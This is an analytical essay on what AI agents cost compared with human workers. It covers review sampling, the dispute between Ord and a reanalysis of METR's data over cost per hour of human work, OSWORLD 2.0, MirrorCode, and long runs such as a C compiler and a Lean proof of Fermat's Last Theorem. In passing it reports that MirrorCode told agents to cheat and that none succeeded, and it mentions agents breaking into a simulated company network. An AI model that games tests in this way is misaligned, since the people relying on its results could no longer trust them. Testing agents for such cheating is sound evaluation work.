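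Checking a random sample saves less than it seems to when a single error can ruin the result. A sample of one tenth of the work has a 90% chance of missing a single fault, and a 35% chance of missing all the faults if there are ten independent ones. Sampling therefore works well for estimating the error rate in 10,000 customer records, where one wrong entry does little harm, but it would probably miss the one line of a payment system that charges customers twice.

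If a reviewer is paid $120 an hour, reading a tenth of a month-long project instead of all of it saves about $3,500. Suppose the project may contain one fault that would cost $20,000, and that a full review would catch it 90% of the time but a review of the sample only 10% of the time. Sampling then saves money on average only if the chance that the fault exists is below about 22%.

### Which work is cheap to check

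Work is cheapest to check when a program can measure the result. Examples include making software run faster, writing a proof that a computer can verify, and moving a program to another language when the old version can supply the right answers. A customer can then run dozens of attempts and keep the best. A person can also check some visual work quickly. Looking at a simple chart takes much less time than drawing one, although someone still has to make sure the numbers are right. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organization now partly automates that step.

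Tests can cheaply show whether a feature works in ordinary software, but a person has to judge whether the design will be easy to change next year. In data analysis, a program can likewise repeat a calculation but may not detect that the agent chose the wrong data.

Research plans, legal arguments, business strategy and graphic design are expensive to check because the reviewer needs much of the expertise required to produce them. A reviewer of a market forecast may have to find the sources, read them and think through the alternatives, which is most of the work of writing the forecast. For such tasks, a review share of 20% may be too low. At 50%, the agent would have to succeed more than half the time to save money, even if its tokens were free.

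## Whether agents get more expensive per hour of human work as tasks lengthen

The break-even tables so far use the same cost ratio, usually 3%, for tasks of every length. This is accurate only if an agent's token bill and a person's wages grow at the same rate as tasks get longer. If the token bill grows faster, an agent could cost more than a person on a month-long task, even if it never failed and nobody had to check its work. Most of the evidence comes from METR's test runs, and two analyses of METR's data reach opposite conclusions.

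### Ord's reading of METR's cost chart

Ord asks whether an agent's "hourly" cost, meaning its cost per hour of human work at the 50% horizon, rises as horizons lengthen. If horizons and task costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same and agents stay equally competitive with people. If task costs grow faster than horizons, agents can do longer tasks each year, but at a higher hourly cost.

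To compare costs across task lengths, Ord used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots the horizon each model reaches against spending on tokens, with both axes logarithmic. METR's total spending on each model was unsuitable because METR lets agents work until more tokens stop helping, and sometimes well beyond that point, to find the best performance a model can reach. On the chart, the line for people is almost straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise and then flatten.

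On this chart, every line of constant hourly cost has a slope of 1, and lines further to the left represent lower costs. For each model, Ord drew the lowest-cost line that still touches the model's curve, and he calls the point where they touch the sweet spot. If H(x) is the horizon that a budget of x dollars reaches, the hourly cost is x / H(x), and it is lowest where a 1% larger budget lengthens the horizon by 1%. An extra dollar starts to add less to the horizon somewhat before the sweet spot, although Ord describes the sweet spot as the point where diminishing returns set in. This difference doesn't affect his figures.

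The saturation point is where the plateau starts. Ord puts it where the slope has fallen to a tenth, so that 10% more money lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Doubling the budget at that point lengthens the horizon by about 7% and raises the cost per hour of human work by 87%. He acknowledges that the choice of one tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

He read these hourly costs off the chart:

| | Cheaper part of the curve | More expensive part |
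|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at the sweet spot | $13 where the plateau begins |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at the sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Person | $120 | $120 |

The two figures for GPT-5 imply budgets of about $10 and $240, so a horizon 2.7 times as long required about 24 times the budget.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord calls this correlation weak but clear, and concludes there is moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, part of METR's trend comes from growth in inference spending that can't continue, and practical use of agents will fall further and further behind the trend.

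Ord acknowledges weaknesses in the data. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from that of the older o1, and Ord suspects the true costs were several times lower. At a quarter of the price, o3 would have cost about $88 an hour at its full horizon instead of $350. The correlation depends heavily on these models because they had the highest costs. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest, though models with longer horizons still used more tokens. The sample was also small and unrepresentative, and some curves jump at the end because the model gave no answer until its budget had almost run out.

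Ord's charts relate cost to horizon. They don't plot hourly cost against release date, so the claim that costs are rising over time depends on horizons having grown. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that every model he analysed was state of the art at release, so his analysis misses how quickly a given capability gets cheaper afterwards.

Ord allows for falling prices, saying that customers would have to wait for them. At its full horizon, o3 cost 2.9 times as much as a person. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, as the MIT researchers estimated, inference would cost no more than the person after about six to eight months. A model ten times as expensive as o3 would need another 12 to 17 months.

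### Larger tasks and higher cost ratios

A higher bill per task doesn't necessarily make an agent less competitive with people. Suppose one agent costs $3 to run on a one-hour task and its successor costs $120 to run on a 40-hour task. The second bill is 40 times as high, but both agents cost 2.5% as much as a person paid $120 an hour. An agent that cost $120 to run on the one-hour task would cost as much as the person.

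Ryan Greenblatt separates these cases in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He illustrates the difference by plotting horizon against budget, using made-up data. The curve for people is a straight line. An agent's curve starts roughly parallel to it, with cost proportional to task length, and later levels off. A better model lowers the cost a little and extends the straight part to longer tasks.

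If the horizontal axis instead shows cost as a fraction of human cost, this kind of progress moves the curve almost straight up, because the agent can do longer tasks at the same cost ratio. Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from raising the ratio, because developers can't repeat those gains for long before the agent costs as much as a person. For work that is easy to check, he expects that eight times as much inference will double the horizon over a wide range. The human cost only doubles when the task is twice as long, so the cost ratio quadruples with each doubling. Starting at 3%, two doublings bring the ratio to 48%, and a third makes the agent almost twice as expensive as the person.

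Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. He thinks some advances depended on a higher cost ratio, probably including parts of the work behind AI systems' gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. His curves are invented, so they can't confirm this.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested something close to this. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave three generations of Claude Opus and GPT-5 models the same harness and token budgets on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They added earlier results on cybersecurity exercises as a sixth. Newer models solved more tasks on all six and solved them more reliably on five. The newer models also used fewer output tokens on four, with no significant change on the other two.

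That is largely the upward movement in Greenblatt's drawing, where newer models do more on the same budget. But newer models also gained more from very large budgets in some fields. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off early while the later ones generally kept improving. Raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average, though the test had only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, nearly doubling the budget from 16 million tokens added just 0.3 points. So a developer has reason to spend more per problem in mathematics, but little reason to do so in ordinary programming. The study counted tokens but had no human costs to compare them with, so it doesn't give a cost ratio.

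### What METR's public runs cost

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's public data found no rise in the ratio of an agent's cost to the cost of a person doing the same task. METR's data give a single total token count for most runs, so the reanalysis multiplied that total by the simple average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models. It then divided the result by the cost of a person doing the task. For each model, it took the median ratio across successful runs on tasks between about 0.8 and 1.3 times the model's 50% horizon.

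For the leading models, the median cost was roughly 3% of what a person would be paid for the same work, or about $3.60 for each hour of work by a person paid $120 an hour. The ratio didn't rise as the models' time horizons grew from minutes to hours. This held when the reanalysis used a wider or narrower range of task lengths, looked at tasks near the 80% horizon, or included failed runs. Some of OpenAI's early reasoning models were more expensive than the rest. Including failed runs raised the medians for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which used many tokens even when they failed.

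The reanalysis also asked how fast horizons would have grown if customers had refused to spend more than a fixed fraction of a person's pay. It estimated the chance of an affordable success as

P(success) × P(cost is under the cap, given success)

and called the longest task on which this chance is at least 50% the affordable horizon. With caps from a quarter of human cost down to 1/32, and also with no cap, this horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months among models released after 2024. The tightest caps ruled out some models, so those estimates use fewer data points.

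A cap of 1/32 is about 3.1%, close to the median ratio, so a large share of successes near the horizon would exceed it. The affordable horizon must therefore be shorter than the unrestricted one, though both grow at about the same rate. A cap that halves the horizon puts affordable agents one doubling, or about three months, behind unrestricted ones. Even the tightest cap shortened Claude Opus 4's horizon only modestly.

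According to the reanalysis, cost adds no obstacle beyond the limits of agents' capability, and customers willing to spend more could have agents do longer tasks sooner than METR's trend predicts.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

The disagreement is clearest for GPT-5. In the reanalysis, its median successful attempt at a one- to two-hour task cost $1.29. Under Ord's method, it needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

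The difference comes from how METR calculates a horizon. It fits one curve to an agent's results on tasks of all lengths, so a success on an eight-hour task raises the estimated 50% horizon even if that horizon is only two hours. Above a budget of $10, most of the further growth in GPT-5's horizon came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord divides a budget large enough to pay for success on those long tasks by the much shorter horizon.

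Suppose an agent costs $3 per hour of human work on every task it solves. Solving a four-hour task costs $12, so the success counts only if the budget is at least $12. If the fitted horizon at that budget is 1.6 hours, Ord's method gives an hourly cost of $7.50, which is 2.5 times the true figure. The error is larger if some successes use far more tokens than others, because the budget has to cover the expensive ones. A simplified version of Ord's method, applied to METR's runs in the reanalysis, gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median for successful tasks near the horizon. An error that varies this much between models can also create a false trend.

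Ord's budget still matters to a customer, because a failed run may use all of it. If a success costs $1.29 and every failure uses a full $10, each success on a 1.5-hour task that GPT-5 completes half the time costs $11.29 on average. That is nearly nine times the median, but only about 6% of the $180 a person would cost. The objection therefore seems right about the level of GPT-5's costs, which were much further below a person's than they appeared in Ord's chart.

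### How far the 3% figure can be trusted

The 3% figure covers only successful runs. Agents solve few of the longest tasks, probably those that need the fewest tokens. The reanalysis shows this selection effect, as the cost ratio of successful runs falls when tasks get longer. Including failed runs reduces the problem, but the number of tokens a success would have taken can't be estimated from a failed run. At the 50% horizon, agents fail once for every success on average, so if a failure costs three times as much as a success, the cost per success rises from 3% to 12%.

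The price estimate is also rough. The simple average of GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output prices is $24 per million tokens. At that rate, the 10,000-step run priced earlier would cost about $24,000, compared with $876 if the provider charges the cached price for 99% of the input. If METR's totals include all the text that agents reread, the reanalysis overstates the cost of long runs in particular, and the true ratio may fall with task length. If the totals leave out rereading, the reanalysis understates those costs instead. The reanalysis reports that its estimates were reasonably close to the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks.

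In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, METR researcher David Rein said that agents were still much cheaper than people but that he didn't know the exact costs, partly because of caching. He expects very long tasks to become expensive as models get better at using more computing power.

Harnesses also differ between models, since METR picks one for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. Rein says that in many of METR's harnesses the model proposes several actions, reviews them and chooses the best, which uses more tokens than taking the first one. A move to simpler harnesses could therefore hide a rise in the cost of the models themselves. According to the reanalysis, harnesses would have to change costs manyfold to affect the trend. That is possible, since LongHorizon-Harness more than tripled one model's token use and cut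 another's by a third.

The largest gap in the evidence is on long tasks. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and a month of work is 160 hours. A small rise in the ratio of agent cost to human cost as tasks lengthen could go unnoticed in the existing data and still matter over a month of work. The table starts with a ratio of 3% on a five-hour task and extends it over five doublings of task length, to 160 hours.

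| Rise in the cost ratio with each doubling of task length | Cost ratio at 160 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| 20% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 100% | 96% |

The last row describes an agent that resends its full history at every step, so its input quadruples when the task doubles in length. The first row is roughly what to expect from an agent that compacts its history. A 20% drift would be hard to see in METR's data because it would raise the ratio by only about half between one-hour and five-hour tasks, and token use can easily differ by a factor of two between runs of the same task.

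### Spending more on the same tasks

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, shows much higher cost ratios for a different kind of work. Its 108 tasks require an agent to operate a computer through the screen, for example to fill in an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The table compares each agent's average cost per task with $192, the cost of 1.6 hours of human work at $120 an hour. The last column divides each agent's total spending by the number of tasks it completed.

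| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per attempt | Approximate cost ratio | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | $72.40 | 38% | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | $33.60 | 18% | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | $25.50 | 13% | $196 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | $2.40 | 1% | $52 |

By the break-even rule, an attempt is worth making only if the success rate exceeds the cost ratio. Even without the cost of review, Opus 4.8 fails this test, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are close to breaking even, and MiniMax M3 passes. The comparison is crude because it sets an average bill against a median task time and values human work at $120 an hour, which is more than many office workers cost. All of these models also have successors. Still, the 3% ratio from METR's programming tasks, which are almost entirely text, clearly doesn't carry over to work done through a graphical interface.

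The number of tokens needed for each further success rises steeply, long before agents come close to completing every task. GPT-5.5 completes roughly 14% of tasks with about 37,000 output tokens per task, or fewer than 3,000 for each percentage point. Beyond that, the two Opus models use about 25,000 to 30,000 more tokens for each additional point. In dollars, going from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7 costs about $1.60 per attempt for each extra point, slightly less than GPT-5.5's own average of $2, but going from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 costs about $16 per point.

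Most of the extra tokens go into work that remains unfinished. On a score that gives credit for partial progress, GPT-5.5 is already within about five points of Opus 4.8. Raising GPT-5.5's limit from 150 steps to 500 hardly changes its completion rate.

This result supports part of Ord's case, since Opus 4.8 scores only 2.4 percentage points higher than its predecessor on the same tasks but costs more than twice as much. In Greenblatt's terms, this is inference scaling. But *OSWORLD 2.0* gives average costs over all its tasks and doesn't report how cost changes with task length.

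It does report how success changes with task length. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 complete 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completes more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completes any of the longer ones. Even if each attempt cost the same fraction of a person's pay at every length, the cost per hour of finished work would at least double from the shortest tasks to the 137-to-163-minute ones, and would be infinite for the longer ones.

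### Measurements that could decide it

Ord's chart shows that a given agent gets more expensive per hour of work as tasks approach the limit of what it can do. The reanalysis shows that successes near the horizon stayed cheap from one model to the next, on tasks of up to several hours. Both can be true if each new model moves the expensive part of the curve to longer tasks. Whether the cheap part will extend to month-long work is still unknown.

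In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. A person is the better buy only above that budget. The measure was tried on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two frequent contributors and made the very uncertain estimate that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% improvement in speed.

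METR ran agents on the problem, spending more than $10,000 in total, and found expenditure horizons between $0 and about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, and that METR didn't test the newest models available when it published. At $150 an hour, $3,000 pays for 20 hours of a person's work.

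Within each run, the agent's progress slowed as spending rose, whereas METR assumed that people's progress stayed proportional to spending. Running the same agent again may not help. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run would mostly repeat the first one's search. From one generation of agents to the next, however, the expenditure horizon rose from nothing to thousands of dollars, which is consistent with Greenblatt's view. Experiments on rented processors made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and tokens were a small part. A more economical harness could change the total cost considerably, though METR doubts that it would change the expenditure horizon much.

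The expenditure horizon can't be calculated once agents beat people at every budget, because the curves then never cross. METR (2026) lists an alternative measure that avoids this problem, which is to fix a score and divide what a person would spend to reach it by what an agent would spend. This is the inverse of the cost ratio. Measuring it on tasks of 10, 40 and 160 hours would address the dispute directly. The agent's cost ratio at each model's horizon should rise from one generation to the next if Ord is right, and stay roughly level if the reanalysis is right.

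Such a test would need the same harness for all models, actual bills that include caching and experiments, and the cost of every failed run. It should also use separate runs for each budget and tell the agent its spending limit. METR points out that an agent may work differently when it expects to have a day than when it expects to have a week, so cutting a long run short isn't a fair test of a small budget. Separate runs would also give a fairer measure of the models in Ord's chart that gave their answers only at the end.

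In the test, timing three people on each of ten 160-hour tasks would cost $576,000 at $120 an hour. Six agent runs on each task would cost about $35,000 per model if each run cost 3% as much as paying a person to do the task, or about $265,000 at 23%.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggests an easier check, comparing how fast costs and horizons double. The agent's cost per hour of human work rises only if the cost of a task at the horizon doubles faster than the horizon itself. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the task cost every 3 months, the hourly cost rises by about 59% a year. At that rate, an agent that costs 3% as much as a person at a 40-hour horizon would cost about 4% as much when the horizon reached 160 hours, a little over seven months later.

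## What actual runs of days and weeks have cost

Agents have worked for days or weeks on single projects, including a C compiler and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The table lists these runs and some shorter ones on large tasks. It uses a rate of $120 an hour for human work and a 40-hour week. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Run | Wall-clock time | Tokens | Inference cost | Estimated human time | Human setup | Outcome | Cost ratio |
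|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding gotree, a biology program | 14 hours | — | $251 | 2–17 weeks | — | Passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests | 0.3%–2.6% |
| Rebuilding one of the largest MirrorCode programs | 19 days | — | $2,600 | — | — | — | — |
| Writing a C compiler | 2 weeks, 16 agents | 2 billion input, 140 million output | Just under $20,000 | — | Tests and harness, hours unknown | Works, with gaps | — |
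| Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days, dozens of agents | 6 billion output, input unknown | — | — | Special platform, hours unknown | Complete | — |
| Formalizing Vinogradov's three primes theorem | 3 days | — | Three subscriptions | — | Same platform | Complete | — |
| Decompiling a shooter game | 3 months, 4 agents | 500 billion | — | — | — | About 80% done | — |
| Migrating Stripe's code | 1 day | — | — | Over 2 months for a team | — | Complete | — |
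| Breaking into a simulated company network | — | — | $168 (median) | — | — | Succeeded in every completed run | — |

Only the gotree run has both a price and a human completion time for the same task. For several of the others, we can use list prices to estimate the bill roughly, then work out how long a person would have to take for the agent to be cheaper.

### MirrorCode

The best cost data on long runs come from MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times and has the documentation and some example tests, but it has no internet access or human help. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, which range from small Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools.

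The agent solves a task only if its program produces exactly the same output as the original on every test. Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent never sees about a third of them, so it can't pass by storing the right answers in a table. Epoch AI scores the finished code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program. It also told agents to cheat, and none managed to.

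Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program biologists use to work with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Gotree has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost $9,600 to $81,600 at $120 an hour. Claude's run therefore cost 0.3% to 2.6% as much as the engineer would, or 0.4% to 3.3% at the median US developer's $95 an hour. This is roughly at or below the 3% found in METR's runs, where the tasks took people at most a few hours. The ratio didn't rise on this much longer task, though one program can't establish a trend.

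No agent solved gotree under the benchmark's rule. The best versions failed one test out of 2,001, for a rarely used command that edits dates. Epoch AI considers them near-perfect, and most customers would probably agree. In *Import AI 466*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark quotes the MirrorCode paper as saying that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, at $100 to $400 each. With the same human times, those costs widen the range of cost ratios to 0.1% to 4.2%.

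The estimate of human time is a guess, and its upper end is more than eight times its lower end. But it would have to be wrong by far more than that to change the result, because $251 pays for only about two hours of an engineer's work. A bigger problem is that few customers would face this choice. Anyone can download gotree for free, and a company that wanted it in another language would give its engineer the source code, which would probably make the job much shorter.

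Memorization could also make the agents look cheaper than they are, because the target programs are open source and the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorization and failed on some that did. Memorization therefore can't explain all the successes, but it may have saved tokens on some of them. If an agent needed ten times as many tokens for a program it had never seen, a task like gotree would cost about $2,500, or 3% to 26% of what the engineer would cost.

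### The 19-day run

Another MirrorCode run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's summary doesn't name the program or give the outcome. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks, which would mean that the run failed. But Clark quotes the paper as saying that Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. The two accounts may be compatible, since the paper also counts gotree as rebuilt despite the failed test.

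If the run failed, the customer would have spent $2,600 on an incomplete program. Agents that fail on MirrorCode typically still pass at least 90% of the tests. Since $2,600 would pay for about 22 hours of an engineer's time, the incomplete program is worth its cost if it saves an engineer three days. That seems likely on a project that might take months, unless the code is so tangled that the engineer prefers to start again.

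The 19-day run lasted about 33 times as long as the gotree run but cost only about ten times as much, so its length alone would have been a poor guide to its cost.

### How often agents succeed on MirrorCode

When MirrorCode came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. The best models from a year earlier would have solved about 30%, all simpler programs.

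Trying again with other models helped only a little. At least one model had a perfect run on 17 of the 25 programs (68%), compared with 56% for Opus alone. This fits METR's data, in which agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Four of the other eight programs had a run that passed more than 99% of the tests. Agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code.

According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same MirrorCode tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. These results don't settle the dispute over whether newer models are more expensive for the same work.

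The current leaderboard is harder, and its scores aren't comparable with the June results. It drops the small programs and keeps 15 medium and large ones, which agents have to rebuild in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Each model gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, with 99% of the input cached, 10 billion tokens would cost about $6,700, or 56 hours of an engineer's time. On a task that takes a person several weeks, even an attempt that used all its tokens would cost less than the person, if it succeeded. The seven-day limit would have ended the 19-day run before it was half finished.

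These programs may be easier to divide than some other month-long work. A commenter on Mantell and Stewart's newsletter about the launch argues that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little overall architecture, so agents can write them one small piece at a time. That would make MirrorCode more like METR's example of a thousand separate mathematics problems than like debugging a complex system. In its description of the benchmark, Epoch AI answers part of this argument by pointing out that the agent has to devise a structure for the entire program. A program can fit both descriptions, and the ones that agents never solved may be those whose parts depend on each other most.

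### A C compiler for $20,000

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language from scratch. A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini, who works at Anthropic, wanted to find the limit of what the model could do. The goal was a compiler good enough to build Linux.

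The agents worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. The compiler they produced is 100,000 lines long and can build Linux for three kinds of processor. It also compiles large programs such as the database Postgres, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

At $120 an hour, $20,000 pays for one engineer for about four weeks. Carlini doesn't estimate the human time, but says the bill is a fraction of what it would have cost to write the compiler by himself, let alone with a team. The cost ratio is 16% if one engineer would need six months, and 8% if they would need a year. Both are well above the ratio for gotree. The bill was high partly because output tokens, the most expensive kind, were 7% of input, compared with 1% in the 10,000-step example.

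Some of the money also went on duplicated work. When the agents started trying to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a test program that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established C compiler, and only a random selection of files with the agents' compiler. If the result didn't work, the fault had to be in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug. Agents writing a program with no existing equivalent couldn't have used this method.

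The agents' compiler can't replace GCC. It doesn't produce the compact 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 processors, so it uses GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a program that runs, were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration. The programs it compiles are less efficient than those GCC produces with its optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these problems, but their changes often broke features that had worked. A fair comparison with human work should therefore use the time an engineer would need to build this incomplete compiler, which is less than a finished one would take.

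The $20,000 doesn't include Carlini's own time, most of which went into the tests and the agents' working environment. Carlini collected test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs, watched for the agents' mistakes and added tests to catch them. Late in the project, when new features kept breaking old ones, Carlini added an automatic check on every change. Each full week of this work would add $4,800, so a month would roughly double the cost.

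Carlini had also given the same project to earlier Claude models. The earliest ones could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that couldn't handle any large real program. The bill covers only the attempt with Opus 4.6.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In August 2026, according to Anthropic, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that mathematicians have known since 1995. They rewrote every step in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the whole argument. The agents wrote 13 million lines and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. The run used about 6 billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

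Anthropic gives no price for the run. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, the output alone would cost $240,000. If input and caching were in the same proportion to output as in the 10,000-step example, the total would be about $410,000. That proportion is a guess, and running the model probably costs Anthropic less than its list price.

The closest human comparison is a project that mathematicians began in 2024. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the mathematician funded to formalize the theorem has a five-year grant. Five years of one person's full-time work would cost about $1.25 million at $120 an hour, so the agents' cost would be 19% to 33% of the human cost. But the human project is a community effort, and if it took the equivalent of ten people for five years, the share would fall to 2% to 3%. The agents also finished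 years earlier, which may be worth more to some customers than any saving in wages.

People did little during the run. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. They sometimes told the agents which part was urgent. Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of all the theorems and how they depend on each other. Agents used the map to choose what to prove next. They usually checked that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

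DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, names four people who built Prove2Me. Their hours are a setup cost that was not counted, although it can be spread across other projects. The agents also adapted 106 files from earlier human projects and relied on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that volunteers have written in Lean. A company working in a field without such a library would have to pay for more of the groundwork.

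The failed attempts still contributed about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding text that software generated automatically. Anthropic's token count seems to cover only the successful run, so the full bill was higher.

The agents were bad at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, a major part of the proof. They finished it that evening, so anyone using the plan to decide whether to keep paying would have been much too pessimistic. The agents in the SWE-bench study discussed earlier made the opposite mistake and underestimated their token use.

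Smaller formalizations can be much cheaper. Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a result about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes, in three days on the same platform, using three personal Claude Max subscriptions. Anthropic also says that Claude used only two sessions and 31 million output tokens to find a new lower bound concerning the Riemann zeta function. That output would cost $1,240 at $40 per million tokens.

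### Three months on a video game

The largest run by token count is a programmer's attempt to decompile a shooter game, which means reconstructing readable source code from the finished program. According to SnipVote's *500B tokens later* (2026), three agents did the work and a fourth reviewed it. They used about 500 billion tokens in three months and finished about 80% of the game. The rebuilt version starts, shows its main menu and loads maps. These figures come from AI-written summaries of the programmer's account, so they are less reliable than those for the other runs.

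The summaries give no dollar cost, but a smaller project allows a rough estimate. Willison (2026) recorded a coding session that used about 33 million tokens, nearly all of them cached input, and would have cost $23.28 at API prices, or about 70 cents per million tokens. At that rate, 500 billion tokens would cost about $350,000. The programmer may have paid far less by using subscriptions, as Willison did, but a company paying by the token would have to budget for the larger sum.

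The remaining fifth of the game could be expensive too, since it will take more than a fifth of the tokens if the agents did the easy functions first.

Each agent averaged about 1.4 billion tokens a day, more than the entire two-week, 10,000-step run priced earlier. The programmer eventually made the agents compact their history when it filled 42% of the context window instead of 90%, because outdated versions of the code were misleading them.

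### How long a person would have to take

Most of these runs have no reliable figure for how long a person would take to do the same work, so the next table shows how long a $120-an-hour engineer could work for the price of the inference. If a person would need longer than that to get the same result, the inference costs less than the person.

| Run | Inference cost | Engineer's time for the same money |
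|---|---|---|
| Network test | $168 | 1.4 hours |
| gotree | $251 | 2.1 hours |
| 19-day MirrorCode run | $2,600 | 22 hours |
| C compiler | $20,000 | 4 weeks |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | $240,000–$410,000, estimated | 50–85 weeks |
| Shooter game | $350,000, estimated | 73 weeks |

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against the institute's hardest simulated company network cost a median of $168. A specialist charging $300 an hour would have to finish in about 34 minutes to cost less. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the $168 figure may not apply to a real one.

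The agents also have a clear advantage on gotree, and very likely have one on the C compiler, since few engineers could write even an incomplete compiler in four weeks. Their advantage on the game is uncertain. A skilled engineer might need more than 73 weeks to decompile 80% of a modern shooter, but that depends on the game's size and how much of its code comes from known libraries.

Agents can look cheaper when compared with a whole team's wages. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* repeats a claim from early testing at the payments company Stripe that Claude Fable 5 changed a 50-million-line codebase in one day, a job that would have taken a full team more than two months by hand. Five people working for two months would cost about $200,000. The saving is unknown because the agent's bill is not given, and the human time is an estimate from a customer whose success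 Anthropic used to promote the model.

### Why these projects suit agents

In the projects reported in the most detail, the agents had a nearly exact description of what to produce. A MirrorCode agent can run the original program to check how it behaves, the C compiler's agents could compare their results with GCC's, and Lean accepts or rejects each proof. Most customers have to write their own description, and a mistake in it can leave agents working on the wrong thing for days.

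The tests were also unusually cheap, because the programs being copied supplied the right answers. Writing gotree's 2,001 tests by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 167 hours and cost $20,000, or 80 times as much as the agent's run. The agent would still save most of the money if an engineer needed 17 weeks to write the program, but if the engineer needed only two weeks, the tests alone would cost twice as much as the engineer. In practice an agent could draft many of the tests, and an engineer would want some too, so the extra cost of tests for the agent's version would be smaller, though it could still easily exceed the cost of inference.

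Agents do worse when nobody has written down all the requirements. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether agents' changes to open-source software meet its maintainers' standards. The best model at the benchmark's launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, says models struggle to work out what users want and to respect unstated constraints, so people have to step in. Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work, discussed earlier, suggest the same.

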